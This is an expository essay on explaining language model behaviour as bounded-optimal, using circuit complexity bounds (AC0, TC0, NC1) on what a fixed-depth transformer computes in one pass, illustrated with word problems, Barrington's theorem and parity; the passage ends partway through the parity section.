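# Transformer expressivity limits as resource constraints in optimality explanations

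## What is it to explain a network as doing its best with limited resources?

An optimality explanation explains a system's behaviour by showing that it is the best solution to the system's task. Biologists explain the flight of birds this way, and cognitive scientists explain much of human perception and judgement this way. Researchers have recently tried to do the same for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text one small piece at a time. Almost all of them are transformers, networks that process all positions of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

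Which program is best for a system depends on the system's resources. The best chess program for a pocket calculator is not the best one for a data centre. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, describes one of a transformer's resources unusually precisely. This resource is the number of steps, each building on earlier ones, that the transformer can perform between receiving text and producing the next piece of text. Including that limit in an optimality explanation requires ideas from cognitive science, artificial intelligence and the theory of circuits.

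### The best possible next-word prediction

Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) applies this sort of reasoning, from the problem an animal faces to the abilities it has, to language models. Following the psychologist John Anderson, it describes the problem a system solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, the goal is to predict the next word, the environment is Internet text, and the limits come from the transformer architecture.

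The goal has an exact form. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower a loss. If x is the text so far, y the token that comes next (a token is a word or part of a word) and q(y | x) the probability that the network gave to that token, the loss is −log₂ q(y | x). A probability of 1/8 on the right token costs 3 bits, and a probability near 1 costs almost nothing. Averaged over the true distribution p of text, the loss splits in two:

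expected loss of q = H(y | x) + D(p ‖ q)

The conditional entropy H(y | x) is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The divergence D(p ‖ q) is zero when q agrees with p and positive otherwise. So the Bayes-optimal predictor, which always outputs p(y | x), has the lowest possible expected loss. Its definition does not refer to time, memory or number of layers.

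McCoy and colleagues derived a prediction from this picture. Finding the most probable output for a given input means maximising P(output | input), which by Bayes' rule comes to the same thing as maximising

P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, whatever the question was. Likely sentences start with an advantage. In a task like the rot-13 cipher, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, the advantage ought to be worthless, because only one message fits a given code text and P(input | output) is zero for all the others. But a real network has only an imperfect estimate of P(input | output), and some wrong decodings keep a little of it. Suppose the network's estimate favours the right decoding over a wrong one by nine to one, while the wrong one is a stock phrase twenty times as common. Nine times one loses to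 one times twenty, and out comes the stock phrase.

The test used ordinary sentences from a news service, versions with some words swapped for improbable ones of the same length, and versions of those with the words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, a number that appears less often in text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites both results as successes for this style of explanation. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Developers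 have since replaced both models, so the figures illustrate a derived prediction rather than describe current systems.

The Bayes-optimal predictor itself would show no such effect on rot-13. The prediction comes from combining this ideal with the assumption that networks fall short of it, and the argument doesn't specify how far they fall short or why. Architecture is one of the listed pressures, but the only fact about it that the derivation uses is that a neural network is a statistical system.

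### Why an ideal without costs is often the wrong benchmark

Researchers studying human choice faced this difficulty decades earlier. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe it as a tradeoff between generality and accuracy. Expected utility theory, which holds that people choose the action with the best average outcome by their own judgment, applies to any situation but is false. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others documented many systematic violations of it. Their catalogue of mental shortcuts and biases came closer to what people do, but it gave little help in new situations because nobody could tell which shortcut people would use.

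A language model can face a more severe form of the same problem. Imagine a text that prints the product of two 300-digit prime numbers and continues "its factors are". The product determines the continuation, so the Bayes-optimal predictor assigns the right digits probability one and has zero loss. Yet nobody knows a method that would find those digits in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Measured against an ideal that ignores computational limits, a network's failure to find them is the same kind of error as misspelling "because".

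Ku and colleagues recommend the Bayesian solution as a benchmark partly because a system's deviations from it show where an explanation needs something besides the task. They do not provide a way to predict how large those deviations should be. Such a prediction requires including the system's resource limits in the definition of "best".

### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, did this for artificial agents by optimising over programs instead of actions. Let f be an agent function, a complete rule that assigns an action to every history of observations, and let V(f, E) be the average utility that f earns in a set of environments E. Perfect rationality is then

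f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E)

with no mention of a machine. Now fix a machine M and let 𝓛_M be the set of programs it can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in 𝓛_M of V(l, M, E)

Russell and Subramanian define Feasible(M) as the set of functions that some program can carry out on the machine M, with each action arriving on time. The optimal function f_opt is usually not in this set.

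Their example is a personal computer playing tournament chess against grandmasters. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the perfect move but lose on time. But a machine with 8 megabytes of memory holds 2^26 bits and therefore at most 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of those has the best average score. That program is bounded-optimal, even though nobody can identify it. The definition also avoids a problem with the older idea that an agent should pick the best course of thinking for each decision. Picking one is itself a computation, and it often takes more time than the decision deserves. Bounded optimality optimises over whole programs, so any such deliberation already counts as part of the program.

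The best program depends on the time limit. If a machine has three procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is known to be six seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs only the procedure of quality 0.5. No program on that machine does better, so the agent's 0.2 shortfall from the ideal is not a defect.

For a transformer, M is the architecture, a program is one setting of the parameters, and V is the negative expected loss. The constrained optimum for a stated class is the lowest expected loss that any member of the class can reach. Russell and Subramanian are mainly concerned with acting too late in a changing world, whereas a transformer uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions, so the limit determines which functions are feasible at all.

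Psychology turned bounded optimality into a working method. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask which heuristic h a brain B should use for a decision, and answer

h* = argmax over h in H_B of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] )

where H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can execute, u is the value of the result, and the cost is what the time and mental effort would have been worth elsewhere. Limits enter this formula twice, as a wall (anything outside H_B is out of the question) and as a price. The researcher states the problem, posits a class of algorithms with their costs, derives the best algorithm in the class, compares its predictions with data, and then revises the assumptions or stops.

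Such an analysis can produce predictions that fail. For experiments in which people judge, for example, which way most of the dots in a cloud are moving, theorists have derived how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn the most reward per second. People gather more than that, although a common criticism in the literature on judgement had been that they decide too fast. The revising step is the weakest, because a researcher who is free to change the posited limits after seeing the data can rescue many theories, and no one has a full description of H_B to check those limits against.

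*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a formal treatment of how language models might monitor their own reasoning, reviews recent work that applies resource-rational ideas to these models. Engineers know every operation these models perform and can specify their limits before observing any behaviour, but they do not automatically know which functions a model can compute under some setting of its billions of parameters. Theorists have made that question tractable by comparing the models with simpler machines.

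### One pass through a transformer

A pass is a single run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the standard formal description. An input of n tokens becomes n vectors, each a list of numbers that encodes a token and its position. Each layer then turns these n vectors into n new ones in two steps.

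The mixing between positions happens through attention. For position i the layer computes a weighted average

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector derived from position j and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one. The weight is large when a "query" vector derived from position i lines up with a "key" vector derived from position j, so each position draws mostly on the positions that matter to it. In models that generate text, a position draws only on itself and on earlier positions. After attention, a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at the last position, after the last layer, determines the next token.

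Designers choose the number of layers before training, and training sets the parameters of those layers. A model with 80 layers applies the same 80 to a text of a hundred tokens and to one of a hundred thousand. The longer text only gives each layer more positions to process in parallel. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this in terms of circuits, where a longer text increases the width but never the depth. Information can move from one position to another at most once per layer. Because the number of layers does not depend on the length of the text, theorists treat it as a constant while the length, n, grows without limit. Real models have a maximum input length, so the growing n is an idealisation, as it is when mathematicians study any algorithm on inputs of arbitrary size.

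Precision is the number of bits the machine uses to store each internal number. To average evenly over n positions, a layer must represent the weight 1/n. With a fixed number of bits, that weight rounds to zero once the text is long enough. About log₂ n bits are enough (20 for a million tokens), so many theorems let precision grow in proportion to log n.

### Circuits and four classes of problem

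A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and the depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the output. Depth corresponds to the number of steps that must happen in sequence, however many gates work in parallel. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each input length n. In the versions used here, a simple procedure can write out the circuit for any n. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

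AC0 is the class of functions that can be computed by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. For example, such a circuit can check whether a document contains the word "refund". One AND gate per starting position tests for the word there, and a single OR gate combines the results, so a longer document needs more gates but not a deeper circuit.

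TC0 adds majority gates to AC0. These gates output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. Mathematicians have proved that no AC0 family computes majority, so TC0 is strictly larger.

NC1 allows only gates with two inputs, but lets the depth grow as log n. For example, suppose someone swaps five numbered cups n times and asks for their final order. An NC1 circuit can combine consecutive pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left. About a thousand swaps take ten rounds. No one has found a polynomial-size circuit family, even with majority gates, that solves this problem with a depth that stays fixed as n grows. Most complexity theorists believe that none exists, but no one has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0.

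P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. One example is recalculating a spreadsheet in which each cell's formula may refer to any earlier cell. A computer can do this quickly by working through the cells in order, but nobody knows a general way to compute them all in a few parallel rounds.

The classes nest:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P

Only the leftmost inclusion is known to be strict. Whether TC0 equals P remains open, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, so many claims about what a transformer cannot do in one pass depend on unproven assumptions about these classes. However, it has been proven that a pass falls within AC0 or TC0, depending on the precision.

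### Four losses in order

With a circuit class in hand, "the best it can do" splits into several quantities. Fix a task, a distribution of inputs and an input length n. Then

Bayes loss ≤ circuit-class optimum ≤ architecture's optimum ≤ trained network's loss

where each term is an expected loss over the whole distribution, not a score on a small test set. The Bayes loss is the lowest that any predictor reaches when computation is free. The circuit-class optimum is the lowest that circuits of a stated depth and size reach; for accuracy in place of loss, He and colleagues define the matching quantity and call it the ceiling of the task. The architecture's optimum is the lowest loss under any setting of one particular transformer's parameters. The inequalities hold because a minimum over a smaller set of predictors cannot be lower than the minimum over a larger set that contains it. Only the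 step from the circuit class to the architecture needs a theorem, to guarantee that every setting of the parameters corresponds to some circuit in the class.

Each step corresponds to a different kind of shortfall. The circuit gap is the difference between the Bayes loss and the circuit-class optimum. It arises from computing in few computational steps, so every shallow machine has it. The architecture gap is the difference between the circuit-class optimum and the architecture's optimum. It arises because this particular transformer cannot implement some shallow circuits. The training gap is the difference between the architecture's optimum and the loss of the network that training produced.

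Invented numbers make the bookkeeping concrete. Suppose the task has a yes-or-no answer, so that someone who guesses with even odds loses 1 bit.

| Predictor | Expected loss in bits (invented) | Gap that opens at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal predictor | 0.10 | |
| Best circuit in the class | 0.60 | circuit gap, 0.50 |
| Best setting of this transformer | 0.70 | architecture gap, 0.10 |
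| Trained network | 0.95 | training gap, 0.25 |

The network's loss is 0.85 bits above the Bayes loss but only 0.25 bits above the constrained optimum for its architecture. Better data or longer training could recover at most those 0.25 bits, and a redesigned transformer of the same depth, still within the class, could recover at most another 0.10. Recovering any of the remaining 0.50 would require giving the model more sequential steps. An optimality explanation of this network would claim that its errors are mostly those that the best setting of its parameters would also make. The size of the training gap is the first thing to check, but a small gap would not be enough to establish the claim, since two predictors with the same loss can err on different inputs.

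A shallow circuit can decode rot-13 without error by counting to find its place in the message and looking up one letter in a table of 26. The circuit gap is therefore zero, and GPT-4's low accuracy on shuffled sentences (13%) is due to the architecture gap and the training gap. McCoy and colleagues attribute the errors to an imperfect estimate of P(input | output), which fits most naturally with the training gap. The optimality explanation for GPT-4's sensitivity to the probability of an answer thus rests on the task and the data, and limits on depth add nothing to it. Depth limits should matter on problems like the shell game, where the answer depends on the order of many steps.

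In practice nobody observes all four terms. An experiment estimates the trained network's loss, and a proof may supply a lower bound on the circuit-class optimum. The architecture's optimum lies between the two, but it can't be located more exactly because searching all the settings of a large network is infeasible. In the invented case, a researcher who had proved a lower bound of 0.60 bits and measured a loss of 0.95 bits could not tell whether the network was the best its architecture allows or 0.35 bits worse.

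## What can a transformer compute in one pass?

Theorists have proved in several ways that every setting of a transformer's parameters corresponds to a circuit in AC0 or TC0. The class depends on what each proof assumes about attention and arithmetic.

### The upper bounds

Most language models use softmax attention, which gives position j a weight proportional to exp(sᵢⱼ), where the score sᵢⱼ measures the match between query i and key j. Every position gets some weight. Proofs are often simpler for hard attention, where only the positions with the highest score get any. Unique hard attention copies from one such position, while average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all of them. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes average-hard attention as the limit of softmax at low temperature, when even small differences in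 score determine which positions get weight. The paper also cites an argument that average-hard attention approximates trained transformers well.

What a transformer can compute in one pass also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) lets the number of bits grow in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps it constant, as real hardware does. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lets it grow as any power of n.

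| Attention | Bits per number | How the model adds n numbers | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | exact fractions | no sum needed | AC0 | survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | constant | rounds after every addition | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | proportional to log n | adds exactly, rounds once | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | any power of n | adds exactly, rounds once | TC0 | Chiang |
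| Average-hard | exact fractions | never rounds | TC0 | Chiang |

All five results hold the number of layers fixed while the input grows. Chiang's two results answer the suspicion that coarse arithmetic is to blame for the limit. If every number had n² bits, a text of a thousand tokens would give the model a million bits for each number, and it would still compute only TC0 functions. With exact fractions, the numbers get longer at each layer, because averaging n fractions requires a common denominator. But after a fixed number of layers their length is still only a power of n. (This last proof leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real models.)

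### From layers to gates

The proof for logarithmic precision builds the circuit one layer at a time and relies on each position holding very little information. Merrill and Sabharwal give the vector at a position c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. With 1,024 tokens and c = 1, the vector has ten bits and therefore only 1,024 possible values. A circuit can compute any function of ten bits with a lookup table. The table has one AND gate for each of the 1,024 inputs and, for each output bit, an OR gate that collects the inputs for which that bit is 1. With the NOT gates at the bottom, it has three levels. For general n it needs n^c AND gates, which is polynomial in n.

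One layer of the transformer then takes five steps:

1. *Scores.* The unnormalised weight exp(sᵢⱼ) depends only on the vectors at positions i and j, so a lookup table on 2c log₂ n bits computes it. The circuit has one such table for every pair of positions, all working in parallel. This takes three levels.
2. *Normaliser.* For each position i, the circuit adds the n weights to get their total Zᵢ. Call the number of levels this takes a.
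3. *Weighted values.* Dividing a weight by Zᵢ and multiplying the vector at j by the result involves only three short numbers, so another lookup table does it in three levels.
4. *Average.* The circuit adds the n weighted vectors, which takes a levels again.
5. *Feed-forward step.* The new vector at position i depends on the averages at i and the old vector at i. A last lookup table computes it in three levels.

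That makes 9 + 2a levels per layer. Turning the tokens and their positions into vectors takes three more, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a)L

The length n does not appear in this formula, so if a were 5, an 80-layer transformer would become a circuit 1,523 levels deep for a text of any length.

A lookup table for either of the two sums would be too large, because a sum over n positions depends on at least n bits and a table for n bits has 2^n rows. No other AC0 circuit can compute the sums either. If all weights are equal and the values are zeros and ones, the average is the fraction of ones. Comparing it with one half gives the majority of n bits, which no AC0 family computes.

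Majority gates make the sums possible because they can be used to count. With some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate checks whether at least k of its remaining inputs are 1. If three of five bits are 1, the gates for "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3" output 1, and the gates for 4 and 5 output 0. The count is exactly 3 when the gate for 3 outputs 1 and the gate for 4 outputs 0. An OR gate over the checks for each odd count gives the last binary digit of the total, and similar gates give the other digits. Adding n longer numbers also involves carrying between columns, but a classical construction still does this in constant depth. To add floating-point numbers, which have an exponent, Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit shifts each one into a long whole number, adds these exactly and cuts the total back to the available bits.

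Unique hard attention avoids the sums. It finds the largest of n scores, an operation that Chiang says needs no majority gates. A circuit can compare all pairs of scores in parallel, then use one AND gate per score to check that no other score is larger.

With constant precision, even softmax attention stays within AC0, because rounding prevents it from counting past a fixed limit. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a running count that rounds at every step stops there no matter how many more ones are added. Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a machine with finitely many states. Rounded addition preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the machine adds the same number to both. Repeating a sequence of additions therefore can never take the machine through a cycle of different totals. A classical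 theorem places all machines without such cycles in AC0.

This bound describes what happens once a text is long enough, and the length required can be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal's follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), calculates how long a text can get before equal attention weights all round to zero. The limit is about 2^26 (67 million) tokens in the 16-bit format but only about 2,000 in an 8-bit format. For most texts, logarithmic precision is therefore the better model, and TC0 is the relevant class.

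Li and colleagues object that the TC0 proofs assume sums are computed exactly and rounded once at the end, whereas real machines round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. They show that the TC0 bound holds even with this rounding for numbers without an exponent. It is still unknown whether it also holds for logarithmic-precision floating-point numbers rounded at every step.

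### Why new weights do not help

The parameters enter the circuit only as entries in its lookup tables. Fine-tuning, better data or a different training objective would change the entries but not the number of levels. The proof does not require attention scores to come from queries and keys, since any function that a machine can compute with about log n bits of memory would fit in the same tables. The bound therefore covers every setting of the parameters, including those no training method would find, so the circuit-class optimum is a lower bound on the loss of all of them. Adding layers makes the circuit deeper, but the circuit family stays in TC0 as long as the number of layers does not grow with n. The argument stops applying when a model writes tokens and reads them back as input.

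The bound also has to exclude circuit families that no algorithm can construct. For example, no algorithm can decide, given an input of length n, whether the n-th computer program in some fixed list ever stops running. Yet a family of tiny circuits solves this task. The answer depends only on n, so each input length needs only a circuit that always outputs 1 or one that always outputs 0. No algorithm can determine which of the two is right for every n.

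Uniformity rules out such families by requiring a simple procedure that describes the circuit for every n. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, this procedure is a machine that prints the whole circuit using only about log n bits of working memory. The follow-up uses a stricter condition. Given n and the index numbers of two gates, a machine must, in about log n steps, determine the gates' types and whether a wire connects them. Chiang's results also meet this condition. This is probably possible because a transformer applies the same layers at every position, so the circuit consists of many copies of a few blocks, wired in a regular pattern.

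### How tight the bounds are

Li and colleagues show that these two upper bounds are tight if the transformer can be wide enough. When the length of its vectors can grow as any power of n, fixed-depth transformers with constant precision compute exactly the functions in AC0, and those with logarithmic precision compute exactly the functions in TC0. With logarithmic precision, width helps because one position can collect the whole input in a single long vector, and the feed-forward steps can then evaluate the circuit's gates.

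The equality holds when each input length can have its own network, which makes the classes here non-uniform, and when the vectors can grow with the text. Real models meet neither condition, because they have one set of weights and vectors of fixed length. Li and colleagues also prove that transformers whose vectors grow only as log n compute strictly fewer functions. Some of the gap between a model of realistic width and the best shallow circuit must therefore come from the architecture rather than from shallowness itself.

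Merrill and Sabharwal have a different partial converse, which needs no extra width. They construct a transformer with 2d layers that can run any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains a description of the circuit. Each pair of layers evaluates one level of gates. In the first layer, each token that stands for an input of a gate fetches the current value of that input. In the second, each gate's token averages the values of its inputs and compares the average with the gate's threshold. The researchers designed the weights themselves, and nothing guarantees that training would find them, but the construction uses attention to look up and average values, which it does well.

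### What is proved and what is conjectured

The upper bounds are proven, but using one to show that transformers cannot do something requires a problem outside the class. Known problems outside AC0 include majority and parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), so a constant-precision transformer provably fails at both on long enough inputs.

Such problems are scarce for TC0. One is computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs and a 1 marks a job the worker can do, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Using the stricter form of uniformity, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude, without relying on any conjecture, that no logarithmic-precision transformer computes permanents. But nobody knows a fast way to compute them on an ordinary computer either, so this example doesn't isolate the effect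 of having few sequential steps.

The more telling problems are easy for an ordinary computer and seem to need many steps in order. Chiang uses Boolean formulas such as

(0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1)

Transformers can check in one pass whether such a formula is well formed, with every bracket closed in the right place. Deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete, so simple circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into this one. If constant-depth threshold circuits could evaluate all formulas, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, no transformer in the TC0 rows of the table can evaluate all formulas in one pass.

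Merrill and Sabharwal list further tasks that a transformer cannot do in one pass if TC0 differs from P. Two of them are solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that trained transformers could give a hint about whether TC0 and NC1 differ. If a model learned an NC1-complete problem and generalised perfectly to instances harder than those it was trained on, this would be some evidence that the classes are equal. Failure would be less informative, because training often doesn't find solutions that exist. The same asymmetry affects an optimality explanation that predicts failure on these tasks, because the prediction depends on the conjecture that the classes differ. If a model succeeded, this might count against the conjecture instead of the explanation.

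The results also concern only exact solutions. A circuit that gets a problem wrong on some inputs may still get it right on most. The ceiling of He and colleagues measures how large a share of inputs a circuit can get right, and determining that share requires separate arguments.

### Word problems

The standard test case for these ideas comes from group theory. A finite group is a finite collection of reversible moves that contains the move "do nothing", the reverse of every move, and the combined effect of any two moves. The word problem of a group is to take a sequence of its moves and name their combined effect. (Theorists often use the yes-or-no version, which asks whether the moves cancel out.)

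Take five cups, a to e, in positions 1 to 5. Move A rotates the first three positions: the cup in position 1 goes to 2, the cup in 2 goes to 3, and the cup in 3 goes to 1. Move B does the same to the last three, from 3 to 4, from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 3. The sequence A, B, A, B gives

abcde → cabde → caebd → ecabd → ecdab

With the same moves in the order A, A, B, B, the cups end up as bcdea, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to determine the result. The pairing method that places the problem in NC1 still saves time. A followed by B turns abcde into caebd, and applying that combined rearrangement twice gives ecdab in two rounds instead of four. Moves A and B generate 60 rearrangements, which form the group A5.

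The group Z60 also has 60 elements, which are the turns of a minute hand from 0 to 59 minutes. Turns of 25, 50, 10 and 40 minutes add up to 125, which leaves the hand 5 minutes past where it started. The order of the turns doesn't affect the answer. A TC0 circuit can solve this word problem because it can add n numbers and find the remainder after division by 60, both in constant depth. A language model's inputs and outputs would be very similar in the two tasks, with 60 possible symbols and 60 possible answers in each.

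Some groups in which order matters are easy too. Suppose a game piece sits on a ring of three squares, facing clockwise, and has two moves, F (one step forward) and T (turn round). A circuit can work out where the sequence F, T, F, F, T, F leaves the piece without following it step by step. It first counts the turns before each F, for every F at the same time, and gets 0, 1, 1 and 2. An even count means a clockwise step and an odd count means an anticlockwise one, so the steps are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The circuit then adds these up and gets zero, so the piece is back where it began. These two rounds of counting would also be enough for a million moves.

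### Barrington's theorem

A5, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, does not break up into rounds of counting. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem for rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete. Li and colleagues state the theorem for S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements, but the argument needs only A5.

The proof uses sequences of moves to do logic. Its main tool is the commutator of two moves: do the first, do the second, reverse the first, reverse the second. For the cup moves A and B this gives

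abcde → cabde → caebd → aecbd → aebdc

Cups a and d are back in place, and b, c and e have rotated. Let x be move A if statement P is true and "do nothing" if P is false. Let y be move B if statement Q is true and "do nothing" if Q is false. We then perform x, y, the reverse of x and the reverse of y. If P is false, the two x-moves do nothing and the y-moves cancel. If Q is false, the x-moves cancel. The cups change places only if both statements are true, so the four moves compute P AND Q.

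The outcome for "true" is again a rotation of three cups, the same kind of move as A and B. With different choices of positions, it can therefore serve as x or y in a larger formula. For NOT, one appends the reverse of the rotation that stands for "true". A true statement then yields "do nothing" and a false one yields a rotation. OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of the formula makes the sequence about four times as long. An NC1 circuit has a depth of k log₂ n for some constant k, so the sequence has roughly

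4^(k log₂ n) = n^(2k)

moves, a polynomial number. Each move depends on one bit of the input, which makes the translation from the original problem trivial for a shallow circuit. All the difficulty goes into the product. A constant-depth threshold circuit that could multiply long sequences in A5 would thus compute everything in NC1.

This trick fails for Z60, because turns of a minute hand commute and so every commutator does nothing. On the ring it works for only one level. The commutator of two moves shifts the counter by some number of squares without turning it, and these shifts commute with each other, so commutators of commutators do nothing. A group is solvable if repeatedly taking commutators eventually leaves only "do nothing". Barrington's argument works for every finite non-solvable group, the smallest of which is A5. Every finite solvable group has a word problem in TC0.

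Regular languages divide in a similar way. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading from left to right. Chiang cites a theorem by Barrington and others that every regular language is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, which is AC0 with extra gates that count modulo a fixed number. ACC0 lies within TC0. With suitable encodings of position, average-hard transformers recognise all the regular languages in ACC0, and unless TC0 equals NC1, they recognise none of the others. This prediction is unusually complete because it covers every regular language, but it concerns only what some setting of the parameters can do.

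Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on word problems, with a fresh network for each input length. The tasks included addition modulo 7 and composing rearrangements from S5. Networks that had to answer in one pass received the correct partial results as extra labels during training, so that they would not lack information about the rule. Networks with few layers learned addition well for moderate lengths, but their accuracy on S5 was about 20% most of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. This matches the division between solvable and unsolvable groups. However, the theorem concerns growing n and does not imply failure at any particular length, so training could explain some or all of the shortfall.

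### Shortcuts for machines with finitely many states

Word problems are a special case of tracking a machine's state, in which every input symbol is reversible. Most machines also have symbols that erase information. For example, the state of a light with an "on" button and an "off" button depends only on the last button pressed. A transformer can find that state by attending to the most recent press, without following the history.

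*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) combines such memory units with counters. It uses the classical Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which breaks every finite-state machine into simple parts. If all the groups involved are solvable, the only parts needed are modular counters, like the minute hand, and memory units, like the light. A transformer can simulate each part in a constant number of layers and stack the parts. For a machine with |Q| states, the total depth is at most proportional to |Q|² log |Q|, however many symbols T the machine reads.

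The other resource requirements are high. The guaranteed bound on the width of the feed-forward steps contains the factor |Q| raised to a multiple of 2^|Q|. For the ring, which has six states (three squares and two directions), that is 6 raised to a multiple of 64. The width also includes a term proportional to T, and the bound on the weights grows as T log T. Particular machines can need far less, and two rounds of counting solve the ring. But a constant-depth shortcut that exists in theory may be too wide for any real model.

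### Depth that grows slowly

The pairing method needs about log₂ n rounds, which suggests giving the transformer more layers for longer inputs. Liu and colleagues showed that depth proportional to log n is enough for every regular language, including those built on A5. Each position starts with a table of what its symbol does to every state, and each round combines the tables of neighbouring stretches of text. Their construction could use a different network for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal later removed this weakness in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) by repeating one fixed block of layers about log n times. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction that keeps precision low but encodes positions in vectors whose length grows as log n.

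*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) extends the logarithmic-depth result from regular languages to context-free languages, whose grammars allow phrases to nest to any depth. The transformer needs many blank tokens after the input as workspace, though fewer if each sentence has only one possible structure. For Boolean formulas, Chiang's example of a task beyond constant depth, a logarithmic number of repeated layers is enough without blank tokens. In experiments on some context-free languages, repeating layers and adding blank tokens improved results only modestly.

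These constructions also show how far a fixed number of layers can reach. Theorists study inputs of unlimited length because, as Strobl and colleagues point out, any maximum length would make every language finite and erase the differences between many classes. For inputs of bounded length, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* gives a guarantee: for any regular language there is a transformer with d layers that recognises it on all inputs up to length

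2^((d − 9)/4)

Every four extra layers double this length. It is 64 tokens with 33 layers, 1,024 with 49, and about 220,000 with 80.

An 80-layer transformer of sufficient width could therefore track the five cups through some 220,000 moves without a mistake, even if TC0 and NC1 differ. If such a model loses track after 50 moves, some other setting of its parameters would do better, so at least part of the failure comes from the training gap rather than from lack of depth. Depth may still affect which parameters training finds. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* cites experiments from Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 work indicating that transformers might need depth proportional to log n to learn to simulate certain machines.

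## Why is parity hard for transformers?

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 has parity 1, and flipping any one of its bits changes the parity to 0. Parity is outside AC0 but inside TC0, whose circuits can count, so the TC0 bound on log-precision transformers does not rule out their computing parity.

Trained transformers still do badly at parity. Strobl and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) contrasts this with recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and compute it correctly even on strings longer than any in their training data.

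### One bit among many

Hahn (2019) gave an early explanation in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, first showing that a transformer with unique hard attention can't compute parity. Fixing a small share of the input bits in the right way can control where the network attends, so that its output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the string is, while parity depends on all of them.

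For softmax attention, he proved a weaker result. Suppose the parameters and positional encodings are bounded, so every attention score lies between −A and A. Take two strings that differ only in bit i, where i is not the last position.

1. Before the first layer, the two runs of the network differ only in the vector at position i, by some fixed amount.
2. Any other position gives position i the most weight when i has score A and all the rest have score −A. That weight is e^(2A) / (e^(2A) + n − 1), which shrinks like 1/n. The average at the other position therefore changes by at most a constant divided by n. (The remaining weights also shift a little, since they must sum to one, but the total shift is of the same order.)
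3. The feed-forward step can magnify a difference by at most a fixed factor. After one layer, the vector at i differs by a constant amount and every other vector by something of order 1/n.
4. The next layer averages one large difference, with a weight of order 1/n, and many differences of order 1/n, with weights that sum to at most one. The result is again of order 1/n. The constant grows with each layer, but the number of layers is fixed.

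With A = 1, a position can attract at most 45% of the attention among 10 tokens and 0.7% among 1,000.

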